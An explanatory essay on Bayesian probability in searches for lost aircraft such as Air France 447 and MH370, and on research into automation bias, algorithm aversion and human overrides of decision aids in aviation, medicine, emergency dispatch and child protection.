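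The 60 successes are weaker evidence than they look. If the trials were independent, a calibrated model would have only a 0.85^60 chance, or about 1 in 17,000, of succeeding in all of them. But the ten trials from each flight share a route, and their results were strongly correlated. If all ten always succeeded or failed together, there would in effect be only six trials, and the chance would be 0.85^6, or 38%. The six flights were also ordinary commercial flights, unlike MH370. The scientists allowed for that by letting the simulated aircraft turn more than airliners usually do, but no test on ordinary flights could show whether they had allowed enough.

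Drift predictions are easier to check, because researchers can put an object in the sea and track it. Such checks can reveal large errors. In 1986 the US Coast Guard raised its allowance for drift error from an eighth of the distance drifted to three-tenths. The allowance was a probable error, so the circle it described was meant to hold half the possible positions. If three-tenths was right and the positions followed a bell-shaped distribution, the old circle held only 11% of them (1 − 2^(−(0.125/0.3)²)).

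### What searchers would have seen

Even a perfect probability map becomes wrong after the first failed search if the probability of detection is wrong. Suppose a wooded hillside has a 50% chance of holding a lost walker, and the team that searches it reports a probability of detection of 0.8 when the real figure is 0.4. After one failed search, the planner lowers the hillside's probability to 17%, when it should be 38%. After a second failed search with the same reported and real figures, the planner lowers it to 4%, when it should be 26%.

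Nobody can learn the true probability of detection from a failed search, because a team that missed the walker and a team that searched an empty hillside both report finding nothing. Researchers have to put out objects in known places and count how many the searchers find. Without such experiments, a team leader's estimate of an 80% chance of detection on a wooded hillside is an opinion, much like a scenario weight. The Coast Guard has tables based on such work at sea, but land searchers had much less to go on when Cooper, Frost and Robe (2003) reviewed their methods in *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*. The review, which the Coast Guard paid for, found that people had borrowed parts of search theory for land searches but had apparently never tried to apply it comprehensively. It called for experiments to measure sweep width on land and for better ways of estimating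 the probability of detection.

Stone and colleagues report that estimates of sensors' probability of detection also tended to be optimistic in past searches, whether they came from manufacturers' specifications or from the people operating the sensors. In their own analysis, they therefore capped every sensor's probability of detection at 0.9.

### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. It had been sending its position by satellite every ten minutes. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, used the last position and the time when the messages stopped to work out that the plane had come down within 40 nautical miles of that position, a circle of about 17,000 square kilometres. Searchers found the first debris and bodies on the sixth day.

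The aircraft's two flight recorders each had a beacon that was supposed to send out sound pulses underwater for about 40 days. Two ships listened for 31 days along the planned route and heard nothing. In August another ship scanned the seabed with sonar further south, where nobody had listened, and found nothing.

The BEA then asked a group of oceanographic experts to work out where the floating debris and bodies had come from. The group traced their drift backwards, discarded the results it considered outliers, and drew a rectangle north and west of the last known position that was supposed to have a 95% chance of containing the wreck. In April and May 2010, search teams scanned the rectangle and then areas to the south and west of it, but the wreck was in none of them.

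A 95% zone should miss one time in twenty, so this miss alone does not prove that the zone was badly calibrated. But when Stone and colleagues later ran the drift backwards from the bodies, using the group's own estimates of the currents, the possible crash sites spread far beyond the 40-mile circle. The evidence was much too vague to support such a small rectangle at 95%, and discarding the outliers had probably made the evidence look more precise than it was.

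In July 2010, the BEA brought in Stone and his colleagues, three of the four from Metron. They used a modified version of SAROPS with 75,000 particles to combine three scenarios. The first spread the probability evenly over the circle and had a weight of 0.35. The second, also weighted 0.35, used the nine earlier crashes, in which aircraft had lost control at cruising height and all come down within 20 nautical miles of where the emergency began. The third used the backward drift and had a weight of 0.3 because the currents were so uncertain. The analysts later thought they should have treated the drift as evidence for or against each position in the other two scenarios, instead of averaging it in as a separate scenario.

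The analysts then reduced the weights of possible positions to account for each failed search, beginning with the six-day surface search. According to their calculations, the aircrews should probably have seen debris much sooner than they did. They took this as a reason to doubt the calculations and assigned a 70% probability that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason. As a result, even a position that the calculations ruled out completely kept 70% of its weight.

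The beacons mattered more. The analysts gave the ships' sensors a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres, and each beacon a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 0.92. If they were mounted so close together that they would share the same fate, it was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The analysts thought a shared fate more likely, so they gave it three-quarters of the weight:

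0.25 × 0.92 + 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.77

Suppose, for simplicity, that half the probability lay in the area where the ships had listened. After they heard nothing, the probability remaining there depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks it is that the beacons were working.

| Belief about the beacons | Chance of hearing one | Probability left in the area |
|---|---|---|
| Both certainly worked | 99% | 1% |
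| The analysts' estimate | 77% | 19% |
| Neither worked | 0% | 50% |

The wreck was in that area. Anyone who was sure the beacons had worked would have had almost no reason to go back.

The analysts' 77% figure allowed for dead beacons, but their method still lowered the probability of some positions too much. They multiplied a position's weight by 0.23 for every search path that passed within range of it, so a position near two paths kept 0.23 × 0.23, or about 5%, of its weight. But a dead beacon is silent on both passes, and the analysts' own figures imply a 16% chance that both beacons were dead, so the position should have kept about 17%. Those figures also imply that if the wreck was within range, the silence should have raised the chance that both beacons were dead from 16% to about 70%. The analysts later wrote that it would have been better to estimate the location and the state of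 the beacons together, which would have corrected both the weights and the chance that the beacons were dead.

The analysts had doubts about the beacons at the time, so they drew a second map that assumed neither had worked. That map restored probability to the area near the last known position, and the wreck turned out to be in one of the map's most likely parts. The 2011 search started near the middle of the circle and found the wreck on 3 April, after about a week. The BEA recovered a recorder with its beacon attached, and the beacon made no sound when connected to a fully charged battery.

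Stone and colleagues conclude that the failure to use Bayesian methods in 2010 delayed the discovery by up to a year. Welsh doubts that the method deserves so much of the credit. The earlier searchers also had different information and beliefs, and nobody can now know what result a Bayesian analysis of them would have given. If the analysts had believed that the listening ships had ruled out the area, the same software would have directed the search elsewhere. Welsh also points out that a Bayesian analysis accounts only for the uncertainties its users include. For example, the analysts treated the scenario weights as fixed, although these were guesses too.

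The table supports Welsh on this point, because all three rows use the same formula. To use it, the analysts had to write down a probability that the beacons had survived, which gave them something specific to doubt.

### MH370

Flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 while flying from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people on board. For most of the flight, the only evidence was the timing and radio frequency of a few automatic messages between the aircraft and a satellite. *The Operational Search for MH370* (2017), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which led the underwater search, notes that these data were never intended for tracking an aircraft. The data placed the aircraft somewhere on the seventh arc, a long curve across the southern Indian Ocean, at the time of its last message.

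The rest had to come from the defence scientists' model, which simulated flights under five autopilot settings and initially gave each the same probability. The satellite data favoured two of the settings, which led to the southern part of the search area. In April 2015, the governments in charge doubled the search area from 60,000 to 120,000 square kilometres, about seven times the size of the Air France circle.

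The ATSB took more care over detection than most searches can. The ATSB's *MH370* (2016), which records an expert review of the search, says the sonar had to detect an object of two cubic metres, about the size of one of the aircraft's engines. Before starting work, each vessel had to find five targets on a test range. Analysts marked 646 objects or features on the seabed, and one of the two most promising was a shipwreck, which at least showed that the sonar could find objects there. On rough ground, where rocks might hide wreckage, the ATSB was between 50% and 90% confident that it would have detected the debris. For the search area as a whole, it was more than 95% confident.

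When the search did not find the aircraft, the scientists removed the searched areas from their map. The remaining probability lay in two areas, one to the north and one to the south. Oceanographers then simulated how debris would have drifted from different points on the arc. They compared the results with where and when real debris had reached Africa and the islands to its east, and with the lack of any finds in Australia. The comparison made the southern area much less likely. In November 2016 the experts settled on 25,000 square kilometres, mostly to the north, and concluded that searching it would leave no prospective area unsearched.

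The three governments suspended the search in January 2017 without searching that area. In 2018, the company Ocean Infinity searched immediately north of the earlier area on a "no find, no fee" basis. According to the ATSB's *MH370 search overview*, this brought the total area searched to nearly 200,000 square kilometres, but the aircraft was not found. Ocean Infinity returned in 2025 under a new agreement to search about 15,000 square kilometres more. Lee's *Malaysia Airlines MH370 Search Yields No Results, Agency Says* (2026) reports that it had covered 7,571 square kilometres of this by 23 January 2026 and found nothing. The search resumed on 6 December 2026 and is to last 60 days in total, spread over a longer period. Xinhua's *Malaysia confirms resumption of search for MH370 wreckage* (2026) gives the remaining area as 7,428.54 square kilometres.

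Malaysia's transport ministry describes the new search target as the area with the highest probability of containing the aircraft, according to *Malaysia sets out timeline as MH370 search resumes* (Edwards, 2026). After each failed search, some remaining area must have the highest probability, so this description could be true however many searches fail. Nobody can check its calibration, because it ranks the area without saying whether the probability is 60% or 6%.

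These failures do not prove that the original map was badly calibrated, because they involve only one aircraft. But they should reduce confidence in the map's assumptions, and an update can do this only if the map reserves some probability for being wrong. Suppose an analyst gives the first search area 80%, the rest of the map 15%, and everywhere outside the map 5%. The sonar has a 95% chance of detecting the wreck if it is in the area being searched.

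| Where the wreck could be | At the start | After searching the first area | After searching the rest of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search area | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| Rest of the map | 15% | 62% | 8% |
| Not on the map | 5% | 21% | 51% |

These figures are invented, but they show the problem with deleting searched areas from the map, as the scientists did in 2016. Deleting an area treats 95% detection as 100%. In the example, once crews have searched the whole map, there is a 49% chance that they have already passed over the wreck without detecting it (41% in the first area and 8% in the rest) and a 51% chance that it was never on the map. Running out of prospective areas is therefore a reason to re-examine both the sonar records and the assumptions about the flight.

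### Language models as advisers

An operator can also ask a language model, which may answer confidently without giving a probability. Nobody can measure the calibration of such an answer directly, but evaluators can count how often a model answers wrongly when it could have said it did not know.

Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 factual questions correctly. If the first answers 60% of the other 50 incorrectly and declines to answer the rest, 30 of its 80 answers are wrong. If the second answers only 10% of them incorrectly, five of its 55 answers are wrong. A planner who asks how fast a capsized dinghy drifts has far more reason to check the first model's answer, even though both models answer the same number of questions correctly.

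The guessing rate does not measure whether a model's stated confidence is right. A model that was right 30% of the time when it said "I'm 30% sure" would be perfectly calibrated, even if a test counted its wrong answers as guesses. Calibration is much easier to test in a model than in a search map, because a model can answer thousands of questions with known answers in a day, while a coastguard may need years to collect 100 comparable searches. But good calibration on general knowledge would not show that the model's 70% could be trusted for a missing boat, just as six ordinary flights could not show that the defence scientists' map was right about MH370.

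## When do operators follow bad advice or ignore good advice?

Operators tend to follow bad advice when the aid is usually right and they are busy with something else. They tend to ignore good advice after seeing the aid make mistakes, and aids for detecting rare emergencies make many of them. Psychologists first measured both tendencies in the laboratory, often with students. The results for working clinicians and dispatchers are more mixed.

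### The simulated-flight experiment

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described a study published in 1999 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. They gave 80 students a simple flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could fail but the gauges and map were always right.

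*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on an experiment with the same design, gives a fuller account. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also obeyed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the gauges and map in front of them contradicted the aid.

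On average, these students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, students who had it averaged 83 right responses, compared with 72 for those who did not. Over all 100 events, the aided students still did better, by 89 to 84. The aid reduced total errors but caused some that the students would hardly ever have made alone.

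The 3% figure makes the unaided students look a little better than they were, because the experimenters counted any button press as noticing an unannounced event, even if it was the wrong button. On ordinary events, the same students pressed the right button only 82% of the time. But the lenient rule applied to both groups, so it can't explain the gap between them.

Professional pilots made similar errors. In a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, according to Aviation Today, nearly all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire warning, even though the experimenters had reminded them before the flight of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards, the pilots wrote that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Working with a colleague may not help much. When Skitka repeated the student experiment with people working alone or in pairs,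 the pairs made as many errors of both kinds.

Later research has largely supported these findings. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, concluded that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not prevent it. Some people also look at the evidence without taking it in. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes studies in which participants followed wrong advice after opening the information that showed it was wrong.

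The same article warns that more accurate automation makes the bias worse, because people check it less. Patients as a whole can still be much safer with a more accurate aid, even though each of its errors is more likely to go uncaught. Suppose one aid is wrong in 10% of cases and its operators catch three-quarters of the errors, so 2.5% of cases go wrong. A better aid is wrong in 1% of cases, but its operators pay less attention and catch only a quarter of the errors, so 0.75% of cases go wrong. An error by the better aid is three times as likely to affect the patient.

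### Clinicians who change a right answer

In a 2012 review of clinical aids, Goddard and colleagues proposed a strict way to count automation bias. They looked for "negative consultations", in which a clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. This excludes cases that the clinician would have got wrong anyway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review found rates of 6% to 11% across several medical specialties.

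Rosbach and colleagues applied the same measure to pathology. They asked 28 practitioners, 25 of them pathologists and most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Labs need this figure because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation. Two weeks later the participants judged the same images again, this time with estimates from a working AI model that was very accurate on about half the images and often badly wrong on the others. In each round, they had only ten seconds each for half of the images.

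With the AI's help, participants' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted judgements, a participant crossed that line to agree with the AI. The change corrected an error in 29 of these and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38, or 7% of all assisted judgements.

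The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, but most of the switches that mattered for the DNA test were for the worse. Some of the 38 switches would probably have happened without the AI. A pathologist who says 27% one day may well say 23% two weeks later, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task without the AI. Practice could also explain part of the improvement.

Time pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent (there were 19 in each condition), but it seemed to make them more serious. The final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 28 points with the time limit and 19 points without it.

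The experiment also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has been shown. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a planner would have estimated 40% but settles on 55% after seeing the aid's estimate of 70%, the planner has moved halfway toward the advice and given it a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that participants gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.41 without a time limit and 0.48 with one. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

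Moving about halfway towards the AI's estimate (a weight near 0.5) can be reasonable, because averaging is sensible when two estimates are independent and equally good. People usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice from other people. The better evidence of bias is that participants moved towards the AI's estimates even when those were poor, though less than when they were good.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at each level of experience categorised about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists categorised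 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and the most experienced 46%.

The 60-point fall and the 7% bias rate can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. The 7% is a share of all judgements, including the many in which the AI was right. The 60 points apply only to mammograms with a wrong suggestion, which were 30% of the later 40. Multiplying 60 points by 30% gives about 18% of those 40 mammograms for the inexperienced radiologists. The same calculation gives 11% for the most experienced, which is at the top of the range in the 2012 review. Even these figures are probably too high, because the right suggestions must have helped the radiologists with some of the other mammograms.

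There is less evidence from real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

A randomised trial of language models found significant automation bias in doctors' diagnostic reasoning when the model's advice was wrong, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. A language model's fluent prose might mislead doctors more than a bare number or label, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

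### People who give up on an algorithm

Ignoring good advice can be just as harmful as following bad advice. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) cite an analysis of 136 studies that found statistical formulas predicted health and behaviour about 10% more accurately than people did. They wanted to know why people so often prefer human forecasts anyway.

In the first of five experiments, 361 participants played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw how 15 of the model's predictions had turned out, some saw the results of 15 of their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each close prediction.

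Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants who had seen a model's results were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen that it was more accurate than they were. They conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. They compare this to a driver who excuses their own misjudged detour but stops trusting a satnav that makes the same error.

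Later work has narrowed this finding. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The results are compatible because the aversion in the earlier experiments depended on having seen the algorithm err. Those experiments also offered an all-or-nothing choice, which is rare at work. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to the earlier experiments by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly.

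### Measuring appropriate reliance

To tell good reliance from bad, a researcher needs to know what the operator would have decided alone. In most experiments, the operator therefore makes a decision, sees the advice and then decides again. In the invented example below, four dispatchers each judge the same 100 calls this way. For each dispatcher, the aid's advice matches the first judgement on 70 calls. The first judgement is wrong and the advice is right on 20 calls, and the reverse is true on 10.

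| Dispatcher | Final agreement with the aid | Own errors corrected | Right answers kept | Net gain in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 88% | 16 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 14 |
| Indiscriminate | 88% | 10 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 2 |
| Always follows | 100% | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 10 |
| Never follows | 70% | 0 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 0 |

The selective and indiscriminate dispatchers agree with the aid equally often and change their minds equally often, 18 times each. The two middle columns are the only ones that show which of them can recognise bad advice. Researchers call the share of their own errors that people correct relative AI reliance, and the share of their own right answers that they keep relative self-reliance. A perfect score is 1 on both. Calls on which the dispatcher and the aid agreed from the start, usually the majority, provide no information about reliance.

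Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 used these measures and another 10 used an older approach that looks only at the advice and the final decision. The older approach counts a dispatcher as over-relying whenever both are wrong, even if the dispatcher had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. But asking for a first judgement makes people think the case through, which a busy dispatcher with an alert on the screen might not do. The experiments also relied mostly on novices, who were the participants in 20 of the 22.

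*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) shows that these measures can reveal a lot but can be hard to interpret. The researchers asked 46 lay people to decide from lists of symptoms whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They told participants that colds were extremely common and that dengue was very rare in Europe. Each participant used two AI models, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases, so the second diagnosed dengue far too often. The researchers picked the patient cases so that each model was right exactly half the time.

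With the balanced model, participants corrected 55% of their own errors when the AI was right and kept 58% of their right answers when it was wrong. With the dengue-heavy model, they corrected only 12% of their errors but kept 75% of their right answers. They had apparently noticed that something was wrong with the model and begun disregarding its advice, even when it was right. Yet seeing the advice still raised their odds of choosing dengue over a cold, and as the session went on they chose dengue more often before they had seen any advice. The researchers interpret this as the model worsening base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is.

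Some of the apparent under-reliance may have been reasonable. The cases with the dengue-heavy model included far more dengue than the instructions implied. A participant who believed the instructions and rejected a dengue diagnosis was reasoning well, but if the patient did have dengue, the measure counted the rejection as a failure to accept correct advice.

### The Copenhagen trial

The best field evidence comes from Copenhagen's emergency medical service, whose cardiac-arrest detection software recalculates the probability of an arrest every second. *Machine learning tool to recognise cardiac arrest in emergency calls* summarises a test on 108,607 calls, in which the software detected 84% of cardiac arrests, compared with 73% for dispatchers.

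*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) then tested whether the alerts helped. From September 2018 to the end of 2019, whenever the model flagged a suspected arrest, a computer randomly chose whether to show the dispatcher the alert. The analysis covered 654 calls that turned out to be real arrests.

The model did as well on live calls as it had in the earlier test. Across all 169,049 calls it processed, it detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. But only 17.8% of its alerts were right, while dispatchers were right 55.8% of the time when they suspected an arrest.

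| Confirmed arrests | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The alerts appeared about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest, but dispatchers who saw them were no faster. In 22 calls, a dispatcher saw a correct alert and still did not recognise the arrest. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and say they should have given the dispatchers more training.

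That may be true, but the trial left little room for the alerts to help. It included only calls on which the model had raised an alert, and dispatchers who could not see the alert recognised 90.5% of the arrests in those calls. Even perfect compliance would have added only 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference the trial was designed to detect. The result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. A gain of 7 would mean that the alerts had led dispatchers to recognise most of the arrests they would otherwise have missed.

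Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all arrests but 90.5% of those in the hidden-alert group. The comparison is rough because the trial excluded some kinds of call, but it suggests that the model often misses the arrests that dispatchers miss. An aid with a better overall score than its operators adds little if it fails on the same cases.

The trial also could not detect the kind of error that students in the flight simulator made when the aid gave no alert. The model raised no alert for 15% of arrests, and the comparison could not show whether dispatchers had come to depend on it and listened less carefully on those calls.

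### Why most alerts for rare emergencies are false

A very accurate aid can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alert. Suppose an aid detects 90% of cardiac arrests (its sensitivity) and stays silent on 95% of other calls (its specificity). If 1% of calls are arrests, 10,000 calls include 100 arrests, and the aid detects 90 of them. It also raises an alert on 5% of the other 9,900 calls, which is 495. Only 90 of its 585 alerts, or about 15%, are true.

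| Share of calls that are arrests | True alerts per 10,000 calls | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |

Making the aid more sensitive would barely increase the share of its alerts that are true. Even if it detected every arrest, that share would be 17%. Raising its specificity from 95% to 99% would increase the share to 48%, which is why Blomberg and colleagues call for a more specific model.

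Many people, including doctors, find this surprising. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of a mammogram with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, used where 1% of women have breast cancer. Only about 7% of women who test positive have it, but doctors often answer 80%, the sensitivity. A dispatcher who makes the same mistake will expect nine in ten of the invented aid's alerts to be true, and will soon find that more than eight in ten are false. Nearly one dispatcher in five would see ten false alerts before the first true one (0.846^10 ≈ 0.19). Those dispatchers would be in much the same position as the participants who watched a statistical model make mistakes and then refused to bet on it.

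False alarms may not be uniquely harmful, though. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (2018) describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which some people had an aid prone to false alarms and others had one prone to misses. The two kinds of error did not generally differ in their effects on accuracy or response times.

### Is it a mistake to ignore them?

An operator should act on an alert when its probability of being true exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the harm of acting on a false alert and M is the harm of ignoring a true one. If that probability is 15%, ignoring the alert is the better choice only if a missed cardiac arrest is less than about 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Ignoring it is clearly a mistake if acting only means having the dispatcher check the patient's breathing again, which takes a few seconds, but may be right if acting means sending the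 last free ambulance in the district.

The 15% is also an average over all alerts, and by the time one appears, the dispatcher has usually been listening for a minute or more. Across both groups in Copenhagen, dispatchers missed 54 arrests for which the model had raised an alert. The model also raised 4,283 false alerts, but nearly two-thirds of those calls received the full cardiac-arrest response anyway. The other 1,519 received a lesser response. So when a dispatcher had heard the call and chosen a lesser response, the chance that an alert was true was at most 54 in 1,573, or about 3%.

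Obeying every alert would have meant about 28 extra full responses for each extra arrest recognised. Dispatchers would have dealt with many false alarms, but the service would have sent only 2.7% more ambulances with lights and sirens. Dispatchers who ignored these alerts were usually right about the patient, but the service could still reasonably have wanted them to obey, because a patient in cardiac arrest may die if nobody starts CPR.

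Ignoring alerts becomes a bias when the dispatcher stops distinguishing between them. Suppose the invented aid gives a 15% probability of arrest, and the dispatcher hears gasping in the background, which is five times as likely if the patient is in arrest. The odds rise from 15 to 85 to 75 to 85, a probability of 47%. If the dispatcher instead hears something ten times as likely when there is no arrest, the probability falls from 15% to under 2%. This works only if the aid has not already used the same evidence. The Copenhagen model worked from a transcript of the words, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, so a gasp that nobody mentioned would probably have been new information.

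According to the same article, the Copenhagen tool gave dispatchers no explanation for its alerts. If an alert read "15% chance of cardiac arrest", dispatchers would at least know to expect about six alerts for every real arrest, so a run of false ones would not look like a fault. They would also have a starting point for weighing what they could hear. But a dispatcher who thinks of anything under 50% as "probably not" might ignore every alert unless the service also explained that the threshold for acting was, say, 3%. A figure calculated for each call would be more useful than the average because it would distinguish a 60% alert from a 5% one. The evidence that such figures change behaviour is weak so far. Raees and Papangelis include showing the AI's uncertainty in their list of measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

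## Do human overrides lead to better decisions?

When an aid is well calibrated, overriding it makes sense only if the operator knows something that changes which choice is better. The Copenhagen dispatchers who ignored alerts were usually right about the patient, but even then an override can be the wrong decision.

### The decision threshold and the evidence needed to cross it

The decision threshold is F / (F + M), where F is the harm of a needless action and M is the harm of a miss. If the probability of an emergency is p, the expected harm is (1 − p)F from acting and pM from standing down, and these are equal at the threshold. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless action, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so acting is the better choice at a calibrated 5%. If 1,000 calls each have a 5% probability and each needless action counts as one unit of harm, acting on all of them causes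 950 units. Standing down on all of them causes 2,500 units, from 50 misses at 50 units each, even though it is the correct guess about the patient 950 times.

M should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If an emergency causes 50 units of harm but a response can prevent only a fifth of it, M is 10 and the threshold rises to 9%, so standing down is the better choice when the probability of an emergency is 5%.

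If the aid gives a 5% probability of an emergency and the threshold for responding is 2%, the operator needs information the aid lacks to justify standing down. That information must lower the odds of an emergency from 1 to 19 (5%) to 1 to 49 (2%) or less. New evidence multiplies the odds by its probability in an emergency divided by its probability otherwise, so the operator's evidence must be at least 49/19, or about 2.6, times as likely when there is no emergency as when there is one.

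| Harm of a miss compared with a needless action | Threshold | Evidence needed to override a calibrated 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% | To act: at least 1.9 times likelier in an emergency |
| 50 times | 2.0% | To stand down: at least 2.6 times likelier without one |
| 200 times | 0.5% | To stand down: at least 10.5 times likelier without one |

Suppose the caller sounds calm, and the dispatcher believes a calm voice is twice as likely without an emergency as with one. The probability of an emergency falls to 2.6%, so the dispatcher should still act. A second, independent clue of the same strength would lower it to 1.3%, and standing down would be right. But a calm voice and slow speech are almost the same clue, so hearing both might not be enough to justify standing down.

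An operator can also have good reason to reject the aid's 5% estimate without knowing anything special about the case. If only 1% of the calls that the aid rates at 5% turn out to be emergencies, the true probability is below the threshold. But it would be better to correct the aid than to rely on each operator to adjust for the error.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Operators' overrides are hard to check against this standard because people often learn the outcome only of the option they chose. A judge who detains a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. A child-protection agency that investigates a family can't observe what would have happened without the investigation.

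Leaving out the missing cases doesn't solve the problem, because a judge's overrides can remove the aid's worst mistakes from the data and make its advice look safer than it is. Suppose an aid recommends releasing 100 defendants, and a judge detains the 20 who seem most dangerous. If 8 of the 80 who are released are arrested again, the aid's advice appears to have a 10% failure rate. But if half of the 20 detained defendants would also have been arrested, the rate for the whole group is 18%.

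### Child protection

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an experiment that researchers could not ethically have run. From August 2016, workers at the county's child-protection hotline saw a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a report. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home was 18 or more, the software marked the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it. The fault made the software read some family records as zero, so some scores were wrong.

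De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been. Workers investigated 66% of the reports marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the families investigated, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores should have been higher, compared with 15% of the others.

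Workers did not ignore the scores. Among reports that should have been marked as mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% before the county introduced the tool to 71% afterwards. The pattern described above would not be enough to show this, because workers could look up most of the same records themselves and might have produced a similar pattern without the scores.

The main weakness is that the study compares workers' decisions largely with the corrected score, which is itself a prediction. A worker who rejected a mistaken score of 18 agreed with the corrected score, but the child may have been in danger anyway. Many of the errors were also small. Workers also had an unusual advantage, because they could find the correct records in another system and had learned to use them before the tool existed. An operator with nothing else to check might not notice the same fault.

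*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) measured harm to children more directly, in a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five workers decided which reports to investigate. For a randomly chosen half of households, they could see a score for each child's risk of being placed in foster care. The score was based mainly on the family's history and did not use the new allegation, so the workers always had important information that the tool lacked.

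The trial followed 4,681 children through statewide hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigated the family. The researchers combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect into an index of harm. Access to the score reduced the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, though this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). An earlier abstract by Grimon and Mills reported a 29% reduction in these visits.

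Workers investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and seeing it did not make them more likely to investigate high-scoring children, so following the score does not explain the result. But they chose different children to investigate. Among the children they did not investigate, later harm was lower when the team had seen the score, though the difference was only marginally significant. This suggests they had become better at recognising who was safe. With the score, their notes also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family more often. Grimon and Mills think the score may have freed workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the new allegation meant given that history.

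The workers may also have been judging how much an investigation would help, which is more useful to know than the risk the tool estimated. A child can be at high risk but gain little from another investigation, perhaps because the agency investigated the family last month. In the threshold calculation, p is then high but the harm that acting would prevent is small.

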